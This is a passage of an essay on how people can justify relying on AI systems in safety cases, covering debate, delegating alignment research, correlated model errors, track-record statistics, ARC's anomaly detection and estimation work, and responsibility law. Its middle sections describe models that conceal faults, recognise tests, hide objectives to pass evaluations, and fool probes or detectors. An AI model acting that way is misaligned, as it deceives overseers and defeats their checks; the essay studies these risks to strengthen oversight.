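- A system that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- It will not become much less honest while it is in use.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

The claim that the system is good at the game depends on how widely training explores, because a system that deliberately avoided good arguments during training would never learn to make them. The claim about honesty depends on the theory of debate, including a solution to the problem of obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues present the case as a sketch and list the research problems that must be solved to complete it.

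The case could apply only where some errors are tolerable. A research project can recover from a few false results if other experiments expose them. But one concealed fault might destroy the chemical plant, so its manager would still need independent safeguards.

Debate also leaves the conceptual gap in place when the judge decides. If the dispute depends on whether the score tracks C, the honest debater has to express C through claims the judge can evaluate. She learns something about C if it succeeds, but otherwise she has to guess or side with the debater who sounds more expert.

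### Handing safety research to AI

Chains, track records and debate matter most to a plan to have AI systems do the safety research. In 2023 OpenAI announced that it wanted to build a roughly human-level "automated alignment researcher" and use large amounts of computing power to expand the researcher's work. Barrett and colleagues question this approach unless it also gives human decision-makers the understanding they need.

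The best argument for delegating to AI systems is that they don't have to be perfect. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), Joshua Clymer argues that developers can hand over safety work once AI systems are at least as capable and trustworthy as the people they would replace. Those systems could then work out how to make their stronger successors safe. People would only have to judge systems not far beyond their own level, rather than understand a superintelligence themselves.

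Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) adds that human researchers may be too slow to keep up with AI development without help from AI. He considers evaluating an automated researcher by its results or by the process that produced them. He expects people to find experimental work easier to evaluate than conceptual work, such as an argument about how future models will behave, which they can't simply test. The gaps in an assessor's understanding may be mostly conceptual.

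Comparing AI systems with human researchers is fair, because refusing to delegate is not always safer. If the researchers would miss a danger that the AI systems would find, the public is worse off without the systems. But the comparison assumes that somebody can measure how trustworthy the systems are, which is the problem the manager had at the start of the regress.

Barak (2025), in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, supports using AI in safety research but doubts that an "AI scientist" will solve AI safety. He doesn't expect a period in which companies have an AI that is an expert researcher but have not yet deployed powerful AI systems widely, because capabilities are uneven and improve continuously, and many companies compete. He expects AI to be already in use where it could do great harm by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists.

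Barak also doubts that safety depends on one brilliant idea. He compares it to computer security, which needs many layers of defence and people to install them. In 1996, researchers already knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that data has not changed, but many systems still used it in 2020. An AI scientist's discoveries could face similar delays. The AI scientist would also have to read websites and install outside software, which would give attackers ways to interfere with its work. Barak would rather reserve a fixed and large enough share of computing power for safety throughout development than leave safety to a later stage.

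Barak's argument about timing shows that delegation may come too late, but not that it would be unreasonable if it came in time. His point about attackers applies even to timely delegation, because the manager might trust an honest and competent delegate that an attacker had misled.

### Errors that models share

A developer might respond to doubts about one expert or AI system by consulting several. Goldman's formula shows that this helps only if the others would sometimes avoid the first one's mistakes. Ten copies of the same model mostly share the same mistakes, so consulting all ten adds little to consulting one, although chance variation in their answers can expose some careless errors.

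Different AI models often make the same mistakes, so they are only partly independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

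These studies used questions with known answers, so researchers could count the shared errors. On a question that no person can answer, a shared error would look like agreement among experts. The manager could look for delegates with different training data and developers, and ask researchers to measure how often the delegates make the same mistakes on questions people can answer. But if several models represent the world through the same misleading concept, testing them on those questions may not reveal the shared error.

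### Would deference to an AI delegate be warranted?

Under Barrett and colleagues' rule for warranted deference, the manager may rely on the delegate's understanding of the score if she knows what role the score plays in the case and has defensible reasons for trusting the delegate. Some parts of this standard are easier for her to meet than others.

She can rely on the delegate's grasp only if it has one. Barrett and colleagues define grasp by what people can do, and she can test some of the same abilities in an AI system. She could ask it to predict the score on new reviews and the effects of interventions, and to say how the safety case would change if the plant used a different chemical. If it does all this much better than anyone else, it would be odd to say it grasps nothing. Its ability to explain is harder to test, because she could mistake a persuasive explanation for a good one.

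She can also learn the role of the delegate's finding. Even without knowing what C is, she can see that the claim about concealment depends on it and that an error could leave a dangerous fault in the software. She should be able to say which other safeguards would still work in that case. If she can't, she doesn't understand the finding's role, however well the delegate has performed.

Her grounds for trust are the weakest part of delegating to an AI system. She can measure its competence on tasks with known answers. But to judge its honesty, she can't use her knowledge of human motives, which helps her with people, and she has no record of its answers to questions where lying would benefit it. She may not even know whether its interests differ from hers, which is an unusually severe form of Guerrero's problem. She has further reason for doubt if the system shares a developer or model family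 with the model it assesses.

Finally, she has to record that she is deferring and why, which is easy. That the delegate's explanation was convincing would not be an adequate reason. An entry that cites 500 correct predictions about interventions on the score might justify relying on the delegate for similar predictions, but not for the claim that the model never conceals a fault.

### Spread over many people, or held by none

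A developer may object that no single person understands a large safety case anyway. Hardwig describes a physics experiment on charmed particles whose paper listed 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One of the analysis groups spent 60 more on about a third of the data. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper, and none could have revised the underlying theory.

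Hardwig suggests that a person can perhaps know something without having the evidence or fully understanding it. Alternatively, perhaps only the community knows it, so each physicist may say "we know" but not "I know". He thinks the second description may be easier to accept because it preserves the idea that knowing something requires understanding it.

On either description, somebody understood each part. A physicist who doubted a number could find the colleague who had calculated it, ask how, and have another colleague check the explanation. The FAA also had people who knew something about MCAS, but they did not combine their knowledge in time. Better organisation can solve that problem, because the people who need to talk to each other exist.

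If only the AI delegate understands what the plant's score means, reorganising the staff will not help. Anyone at the plant who doubted this part of the case would have to question the delegate that supplied it, whereas the physicists could question one another and learn enough to object. The developer could count the delegate as a member of the community and say that "we" understand the score, but this would not remove the difference.

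Barrett and colleagues expect understanding of critical systems to be spread over people, documents and other artefacts. The delegate differs from these other artefacts because people could not recover the understanding without it. When an engineer retires, a successor with the right training can study her notes and take over her part of the safety case. If the company had to switch off the delegate after a security incident, its staff would still have the delegate's predictions and the sentence "the score tracks C", but nobody could check whether the sentence still held after the next software update.

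## Relying on evidence that nobody understands

If the AI delegate's predictions keep coming true, a developer may doubt that anyone needs to know what "the score tracks C" means. The plant's manager could rely on the predictions as a driver relies on a fuel gauge without knowing how it works. Some philosophers defend this kind of trust, and doctors depend on it. Researchers at ARC hope to go further, with explanations of a model's behaviour that a computer checks without anyone reading them.

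### Trusting a process because it is reliable

Some computer simulations take more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, call such a process essentially opaque, because people with limited time and memory cannot survey every step of its justification. If justified belief required surveying every step, nobody could justifiably believe the result of a climate simulation.

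Their solution builds on process reliabilism, a theory that Goldman proposed in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine, whose good coffee today makes good coffee tomorrow more likely. Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism:

if a person believes p because of m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then her belief in p is justified

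She doesn't have to follow the steps of m. Durán later extended the theory from simulations to algorithms in general.

Traditional reliabilists require only that the process is reliable, whether or not anyone can show it. Durán and Formanek also want people to have reasons for thinking so, which can come from four sources:

- verification that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation of its results against measurements
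- robustness analysis, in which researchers build several different models and see whether they agree
- the history of successes and failures
- expert judgement, which is weak evidence by itself

People have to justify these reasons too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain ends.

The theory suits simulations better than language models. Scientists choose the equations for a simulation, so they can check that the program solves them. Nobody wrote equations for how the plant's model should review code, so engineers have nothing comparable to check it against. They can compare its reports with known faults, but they have to base their trust mostly on its track record.

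### Medicine and the double standard

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation, and that insisting on simple models could lead to deaths if they are less accurate than complex ones.

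In *Against Interpretability*, Maya Krishnan questions whether interpretability is a clear goal. People usually want it as a means to something else, such as detecting bias, and she argues that they can often do that in other ways, for instance by examining the training data and the results.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. Human decisions are often opaque too, and the reasons people give for them may be rationalisations. Zerilli and colleagues would accept explanations of a machine's decisions in the everyday terms people use for each other, such as beliefs and goals, instead of an account of its machinery. Young (2022) reports one explanation for this double standard from research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues: people wrongly believe they understand how other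 people decide.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that people are opaque but denies that equally opaque decision-makers are equally safe. Human thinking evolved slowly and works similarly in everyone, so people know roughly how it goes wrong. AI models change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. Long experience with human reviewers is therefore poor evidence about AI reviewers, though this does not prove that AI models are dangerous. Copies of one model also share their mistakes, so a blind spot in the model affects every plant that uses it.

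The comparison with medicine has a similar weakness, because aspirin stays the same while a developer may retrain a model several times a year. A more basic difference is that doctors can understand the evidence that lithium works without knowing how it works. In a clinical trial, researchers assign patients at random to lithium or a placebo, so if the lithium group does better by more than chance would explain, lithium is the likely cause. London's examples therefore support using an AI model nobody understands when people understand the tests. They give much less support to relying on a measurement like the plant's score, because people don't understand that evidence either.

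### The reliabilist argument for a safety case

The plant's developer could put the argument to the manager like this:

1. People may rely on a process that is reliable, even if nobody understands it.
2. A long record without failures shows that a process is reliable.
3. The AI reviewer has such a record.
4. Therefore the manager may rely on the AI reviewer.

Step 1 is plausible, but a process is reliable only for certain cases and uses. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that accurately predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients died less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide who could go home, patients with asthma would have lost the care that made the predictions accurate.

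The manager therefore has to decide which past cases count as evidence. A review of new valve software can be grouped with all of the model's reviews, with its reviews of valve software, or with its reviews of software for new chemicals, and the model may be reliable for one of these groups but not another. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism. It is harder to solve when the model has concepts people lack, because two revisions that look alike to every engineer may differ in a way that affects the model's judgment.

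### What a record without failures shows

Step 2 depends on the 3/n rule, which also gave the 30,000 revisions needed to support the claim about gas releases. The rule follows from a short calculation. Let p be the chance of failure in each trial. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

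n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a run of n independent trials with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

Suppose the plant's model reviews 3,000 faulty revisions in a trial and never leaves out a dangerous fault. The manager can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 0.1% of such cases, without knowing anything about how it works. That may be good enough when a missed fault would stop production for an hour. It is less reassuring if a missed fault could kill people, because a plant with ten such revisions a week could, at that rate, still expect a failure about every two years.

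The bound also depends on assumptions that a real trial can easily violate. The table shows how such violations affect the bound after 3,000 apparently clean reviews.

| Problem | Example | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | All reviews are independent and resemble those in use | 0.1% |
| Repeated cases | The revisions are 100 variants each of 30 programs, and the model does equally well or badly on all variants of a program | 10% |
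| Unnoticed failures | Engineers would notice only one omitted fault in ten | 1% |
| New cases | 2% of revisions in use are of a kind that the trial left out | 2.1% |

The last figure assumes the worst, that the model fails on every revision of the new kind:

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.1%

Testing more cases of the old kind would hardly improve the bound, which would still be 2% even after infinitely many clean reviews. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* makes the related point that opacity is a problem in medicine partly because it can undermine efforts to ensure that a model works beyond the cases it was developed on.

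Unnoticed failures are a problem for step 3. If nobody knows which faults the model left out, a clean record may only mean that nobody noticed the omissions. Engineers can avoid this by planting the faults themselves, but they can plant only faults they can think of.

The developer may also have chosen the record. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. If the developer tests 20 such versions and submits one that passes, the chance that at least one passes is

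1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The assessor should therefore ask how many versions failed before this one passed, and repeat the trial with new cases.

### When the model recognises the test

A longer trial doesn't help if a model behaves well only when it detects a test. Some models appear to detect tests without mentioning them in their output. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) warns that an AI system with ambitious long-term goals might look more aligned than current ones, because it would do whatever was necessary to pass evaluations and be deployed.

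Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides a property during tests can leave the same record as a model that never had it. Compare an honest reviewer with one that conceals faults only outside tests:

P(clean record | honest) / P(clean record | conceals outside tests) = 1

A clean record makes it less likely that the model conceals faults all the time. But it doesn't change the odds between these two possibilities, however long the trial lasts.

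Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if independent people cannot reproducibly check it or if the evidence doesn't justify it, though the claim may still be true. They accept behavioural tests as evidence that a model has some ability or that a specific bias is small, but not that it has no hidden objectives. They argue that laws and policies increasingly call for claims like this last one. They base this on 21 legal and policy instruments but checked only four against the original texts, so their evidence for the trend is weaker than their argument about what behavioural tests can show.

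The manager mainly needs harm to be rare, so she may not need to verify that the model has no hidden objective. Engineers could thoroughly check a random sample of the model's ordinary reviews afterwards. If the model couldn't tell in advance which reviews they would check, the sample would be good evidence of how rare harm was during the period it covered. But it would not reveal a model that was waiting for a rare opportunity, such as a week when the gas detectors were out of service.

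Seth and Sankarapu propose adding three kinds of evidence from inside the model, all of which an independent verifier would reproduce. The verifier would test a probe for the property in question, intervene on the parts of the model that seem responsible for it, and compare the model before and after safety training. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

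Those figures are less impressive when deception is rare. If one report in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag about 95 deceptive reports in a million, along with about 10,000 honest ones. Seth and Sankarapu concede that a probe may pass their checks without tracking what matters. If their pilot scheme doesn't work, they want governments to ask developers for narrower claims.

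### Explanations that only a computer checks

ARC wants to predict rare failures from a model's weights instead of waiting for one to happen in a test. Its earlier idea was mechanistic anomaly detection, which ARC illustrated with the diamond in the vault. It would work as follows:

1. Researchers collect cases in which they are sure the diamond stayed in place and the model correctly predicted a video of it.
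2. A computer searches for a formal explanation of how the model's internal calculations produce these predictions. The explanation might be as long as the model, and nobody has to read it.
3. When the model predicts a similar video in a new case, the computer checks whether the same explanation accounts for that prediction.
4. If it doesn't, the model reached the reassuring prediction in some other way, perhaps because a thief will tamper with the camera, and people reject the plan.

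Nobody would need to know how the model represents diamonds or thieves, but the explanation must be neither too broad nor too narrow. If it covers any way of producing a video of a diamond, it will also cover tampering, and the detector won't flag it. If it covers only the exact cases in the collection, the detector will flag every new case.

The method is far from ready. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal view written in 2026 by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, says that nobody has turned the method into a precise mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner".

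ARC now concentrates on estimating how often a model will fail, and in 2025 it adopted the goal of doing this better than random testing (ARC, *Competing with sampling*). Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. Testers would need about 10¹⁸ trials to expect one catastrophe. Someone who knew from the model's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate each chance separately with a few million trials and multiply the results. If the conditions instead always occurred together, the same calculation would give an estimate that was too low by a factor of 10¹².

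ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never relies on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. The 2026 overview gives an example from number theory. Each whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise, and the task is to estimate the average score for numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. If 540 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers score +1 and 460 score −1, their total is 80. Sampling divides 80 by 1,000 and gives an estimate of 0.08. A mechanistic estimate starts from the assumption that +1 and −1 are equally likely and that the scores are unrelated, so the 1,000 results are not evidence about the other scores, which are still expected to average zero. It therefore divides 80 by a billion, which gives almost exactly zero.

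Nobody has proved that the numbers are unrelated, and the estimate would be poor if they were related. ARC's explanations therefore differ from the proofs in proposals for guaranteed safe AI. A computer can check that the estimate follows from the assumptions, but the assumptions may be false. ARC hopes that whenever an assumption is false, some structure explains why, and that researchers can add this structure to the estimator.

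### What the latest results achieve

In May 2026, ARC researchers showed that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling for simple networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic kind of neural network. The method starts with a description of the inputs, such as their averages and how they vary together. It then uses the weights to calculate approximately how the activations will be distributed, layer by layer through to the output, without running the network on an actual input.

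The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 activations each, its method was in some cases more than 100 times better than sampling that used the same amount of arithmetic. The method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times too small for such sampling to measure, with an error below 30%. Events this rare matter most for safety, because a tester who runs N trials learns almost nothing about failures much rarer than 1 in N.

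These networks have only about 330,000 weights. More importantly, the weights are random, so the networks have not learned anything. The method assumes that activations roughly follow a bell curve, with small corrections, and it ignores exceptions that training can create. ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, following a network through training, to be much harder. ARC has launched a public contest to improve its methods for random networks.

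The 2026 overview describes how the finished method might work on a powerful model:

1. Software monitors training and detects new structure as it forms in the weights.
2. It converts this structure into advice for the estimator.
3. The estimator combines the advice with a description of the inputs the model will receive, and calculates the probability of a catastrophe.
4. Developers train the model further to reduce that probability.

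Monitoring has to begin during training because a finished program can be almost impossible to analyse. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient method reveals more than the outputs it gives for each input. If a model's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, an assessor who received only the finished model would have no efficient way to uncover it.

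Researchers have the most results for the estimator. They don't yet fully understand even one nontrivial example of converting structure into advice, and they have spent little time describing realistic inputs or defining a good outcome.

Christiano thinks it very likely that every pattern in a model's behaviour has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that researchers can find such explanations efficiently enough. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. A research organisation may reasonably pursue a goal with those odds, but a safety case written today can't include evidence from a method that doesn't work on trained models.

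### What people must still understand

Suppose the method did work, and the plant's manager received a certificate putting the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion per year. She wouldn't need to read the explanation for the number, but somebody would have to understand how the method produced it. If nobody did, the only reason to trust the certificate would be the method's track record, and no realistic track record can confirm a rate that low.

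An assessor would need to know what counts as a catastrophe in the estimate. ARC's method requires a mathematical function that scores outcomes, and that function needs its own correspondence claim. She would also need to know which inputs the estimate covers. An estimate that covers only ordinary revisions would be of little use for judging code from an attacker trying to make the model fail.

To rely on an anomaly detector, she would have to know how the developer chose the trusted cases. If the model had already concealed faults in some of them, the computer's explanation of normal behaviour would include the concealment, and the detector would treat later concealment as normal. The people checking those cases must be able to recognise a concealed fault, at least in the simpler ones.

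She would also have to know what the procedure does when it breaks. A smoke alarm with a dead battery is as silent as one in a house without a fire, so many alarms chirp when the battery is low, and people press the test button. Nobody can tell from the graph whether the plant's score is low because the model is concealing nothing or because the information the score used to track has moved elsewhere in the network during retraining.

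The engineers can detect some of these failures without knowing what the score means. After each retraining, they could check that the score still rises on examples where the model is known to leave out faults, and that changing the score still changes the reports. They could withhold some of these examples from the developer so that the developer can't tune the score to pass. The plant could also refuse to install a revision whenever the score is missing or has failed its latest check, so that these failures would delay the installation. The plant would still need protection against failures that nobody thought to check for, and that protection can't depend on the score. One example is a pressure-relief valve that the software cannot control.

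## Who can answer for a decision nobody fully understands

If the relief valve also failed and gas escaped, people living near the chemical plant would ask who was to blame, who had to explain the decision to use the AI model, and what right anyone had to expose them to the risk. These are questions of responsibility, accountability and legitimacy. A person is responsible for a harm, in the sense used here, if others can rightly blame her for it. She is accountable for a decision if she owes reasons for it to someone who can punish, overrule or dismiss her. A decision is legitimate if whoever made it had the right to make it for the people it affects.

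Accountability, blame and the right to decide can each exist without the others. A minister may have to resign over an official's mistake that she could not have prevented, so she is accountable but not to blame. A factory owner who hides a dangerous fault is to blame even if nobody can question him. A jury has the right to convict a defendant, although in many countries it gives no reasons and nobody can punish the jurors for their verdict. Even if the plant's manager accepted blame and answered every question from the regulator, the residents could still object that nobody gave her company the right to risk their lives.

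Legal liability is different again, because a court can order a company to pay for harm that was nobody's fault.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which no one can fairly be blamed. He assumes that people are responsible only for what they know about and control. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes what it will do, so anyone who uses it as described can predict and control the result, and is responsible for it. The manufacturer is responsible if the product doesn't behave as expected, such as when a candle explodes, but not when someone burns down his own house with a candle that works normally.

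A learning machine changes its behaviour as it works, so nobody can write down in a manual what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Matthias adds that knowing 97% of lifts run almost perfectly doesn't help us decide who should answer for one that doesn't. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

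The plant's model does not learn while it reviews code, so Matthias's reason does not apply to it directly. But nobody can predict which faults it will leave out, because nobody knows what the score measures. The manager therefore lacks the knowledge that Matthias thinks responsibility requires.

The manager may still be to blame for taking the risk. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is to blame for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Matthias similarly concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers. The manager cannot foresee which fault the model will omit, but she can know that nobody understands the score. If no reasonable person would have relied on the score, she is to blame for relying on it.

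If relying on it was reasonable and she took every precaution, perhaps nobody is to blame. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. People don't blame the technician, and society bears the loss. But at the plant, somebody has to judge whether the risk was reasonable, which requires some idea of how large it was. If nobody understands the evidence, the manager may be unable to excuse herself, and others may be unable to show that she was at fault.

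Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that large organisations produced responsibility gaps long before machines could learn. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. At the plant, the developer, the assessor and the manager might each truthfully say they did their part properly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who expect to have a good excuse will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to be compensated. People may also look for a scapegoat. A rule that somebody must sign for every deployment would identify someone to punish without increasing that person's control over the model.

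### Meaningful human control

To close these gaps, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose a theory of meaningful human control, which Santoni de Sio helped develop in 2018, mainly for autonomous weapons. On this theory, people can control a machine without directing each of its actions, as long as it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means the machine responds to the human reasons that matter in its situation, and would have acted differently if those reasons had been different. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by using snow in the background. It gave the right answers on its usual pictures but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking what people cared about. The plant's model would meet the condition if it reported faults because they were dangerous, and kept reporting them even when a senior engineer had approved the faulty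 line in a comment. People also have to be able to verify this, which is difficult when they don't know what the model's reports depend on.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the machine understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. The same person must understand both. Tracing fails if, for example, programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. It could fail in the same way at the plant if the researchers knew that the score had no agreed meaning but the manager, who would have to answer for a leak, thought that it measured concealment.

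The tracing condition doesn't require anyone to understand the inside of the model. A manager could probably meet it if she knew from thorough testing what kinds of fault the reviewer misses. She could not meet it if she knew only that the reviewer might cause a gas leak under conditions nobody could describe.

Under the theory, people also have duties before anything goes wrong. A pilot should check in advance whether the aircraft's systems will let her do what she ought to do in an emergency, and designers should not make this unreasonably hard to check. A company that buys access to an AI model needs similar help from the developer. Barrett and colleagues found that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could build into their own safety cases, but that frontier developers do not currently provide one.

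Control does not make a decision legitimate. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack may have full control of the weapon, and that control is why he is to blame for the attack.

### Legitimacy and the duty to explain

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), addresses legitimacy directly. By "algocracy" he means government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. Most critics of such systems worry about secrecy and privacy, but Danaher thinks it is at least as serious a problem if people could not understand the system even with full access to it. His argument is short:

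1. Legitimate procedures for public decisions must allow people to take part in them and comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits both.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each new item wherever there is space, so unrelated products sit side by side. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they need the software's directions to find anything. He fears that governments will begin with systems people can follow and gradually come to depend on ones that even the designers don't understand.

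Danaher argues that authorities who respect citizens as equals must let them scrutinise the factors behind a decision, though not in extremely fine detail. He rejects the possible defence that people only need to know a system's purpose, such as identifying likely tax evaders. By this standard, the plant's neighbours need to know something like what the score tracks, which nobody can tell them. Telling them only that the model finds faults would not be enough, and a list of its activations would be far more than they need.

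Danaher allows that some opaque systems could be legitimate, because he thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedure, and an algorithm may be more accurate or less biased than officials. A large enough gain in safety could therefore outweigh some loss of understanding, but somebody would have to show that the gain was real.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* objects that opacity makes government illegitimate only by leading to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public. It also doubts that algorithmic decision-makers have such obligations in the relevant sense. This doubt doesn't help the plant's manager, because she and her company make the decision, and they do have obligations to the people living nearby.

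Danaher writes about public authorities, whereas private companies deploy most AI models. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* covers both. She argues that people need to be able to represent their interests to those with power over them, plan their conduct around the rules, and challenge mistakes. She calls this informed self-advocacy, and argues that it requires explanations wherever an institution is hierarchical and people cannot reasonably avoid it. One of her examples is a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers. Some teachers lost their jobs partly because of its scores, and could find nobody to explain why.

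Vredenburgh wants institutions to explain the rules they apply and the reasons for those rules, with free help from experts, but she does not ask them to describe every step of a calculation. The manager at the plant could say that the company installs a revision only if the score stayed below a certain level during the model's review, and that it installed a particular revision because the score was low. But neither she nor the experts could explain why this was a good rule for preventing concealment, since that depends on what the score tracks.

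The philosopher Lazar (2022) argues that explanations matter because people must be able to check how others use power over them. MINT Lab's *New Draft*, which outlines his argument, states that "reasonably competent members" of a political community must be able to determine that power is legitimate and properly authorised. This does not require every resident to understand the safety case. A retired engineer or a local doctor might check it on the others' behalf. The requirement is not met if no member, however competent, could check it.

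### Ministers and medicines

A sceptic may reply that governments already approve things their leaders don't understand. A health minister can answer for a new medicine without being able to interpret the trial data, and few people think this makes the approval illegitimate.

However, some of the people who answer to the minister can interpret the data. If patients are harmed, members of parliament can question the minister, then the head of the medicines regulator, and then the statistician who analysed the trial. The statistician can explain why the evidence seemed good enough, and an outside statistician can dispute her answer.

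Suppose members of parliament investigated the plant in the same way. The person at the end of the chain could tell them that the score had predicted omissions in the past, but not why anyone should have expected it to keep doing so. The members could not tell whether she had misinterpreted the score, because nobody knows the right interpretation. They could still hold her formally accountable and dismiss her, but her successor would know no more than she did.

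The comparison with medicines does hold if the manager relies only on trials with planted faults, because people understand that evidence.

### What the law has required

Judges and legislators have long had to decide how much people must understand before they approve something. The Federal Court of Australia set a strict standard in *ASIC v Healey* (2011), a case about the directors of the Centro property group. In 2007 the directors approved accounts that listed about A$2 billion of debt as long-term, although it was due within a year. Managers and the company's auditors had also missed the error. The court found that the directors had breached their duties. Justice Middleton expected them to read the accounts, understand them well enough to compare them with what they already knew about the company, and ask about anything that didn't fit. The directors could not delegate this work, although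 they did not need to be expert accountants.

The penalties were light. The court fined the former chief executive A$30,000 and banned the former finance chief from managing companies for two years, but neither fined nor banned the non-executive directors. The case is also easier than the plant's, because the directors knew about the debts and needed only basic accounting to see the mistake. The ruling supports requiring the manager to read the safety case and notice that the score has no agreed meaning, but it doesn't settle whether she may sign once she has noticed.

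Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, gives directors more protection. Section 141(e) of its corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert the company chose with reasonable care, if they reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the state's supreme court said that directors could lose this protection, among other ways, by overlooking an issue so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised.

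These conditions resemble those for warranted deference. Directors would struggle to meet them if they relied on an AI delegate and only the delegate claimed to understand the score. The law refers to officers, employees, committees and "any other person", so directors would probably need a person to present the delegate's findings. They would then have to believe that this person was competent to judge the findings, but nobody at the plant is.

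An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Saying how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a description of every step would not. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

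Even if nobody understands the model, a company can change the data and run the check again to see how the result changes. This may be enough for a customer who wants to know whether paying off a debt would help. It would be much less useful to the plant's neighbours, who want to know about faults that nobody has thought to test for. The ruling would not entitle the neighbours to an explanation anyway, because it concerns people's rights over their personal data.

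American judges have disagreed about how much science they need to understand to review an agency's decision. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court narrowly upheld a rule to reduce lead in petrol, although the evidence that lead from cars harmed people's health was uncertain. Judge David Bazelon thought judges without technical training were dangerously unreliable at evaluating scientific evidence, so he wanted courts to ensure that the agency's procedure let scientists and the public examine it. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that judges had to learn enough of the science to supervise the agency, because otherwise nobody would perform the check the law expected of them.

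Bazelon's approach needs outsiders who can understand the evidence, and Leventhal's needs someone who can teach it to the judge. Nobody could do either for the plant's score. An open procedure would still help, because it would let outsiders discover that nobody could interpret the score. A judge could see why that matters without knowing anything about neural networks.

### Who signs for frontier models

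OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one developer assigns these duties. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and its board oversees the most serious risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. When it published the framework in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained that its separate Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing such risks. The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework gives the final decision on deployment to the chief executive or someone they appoint.

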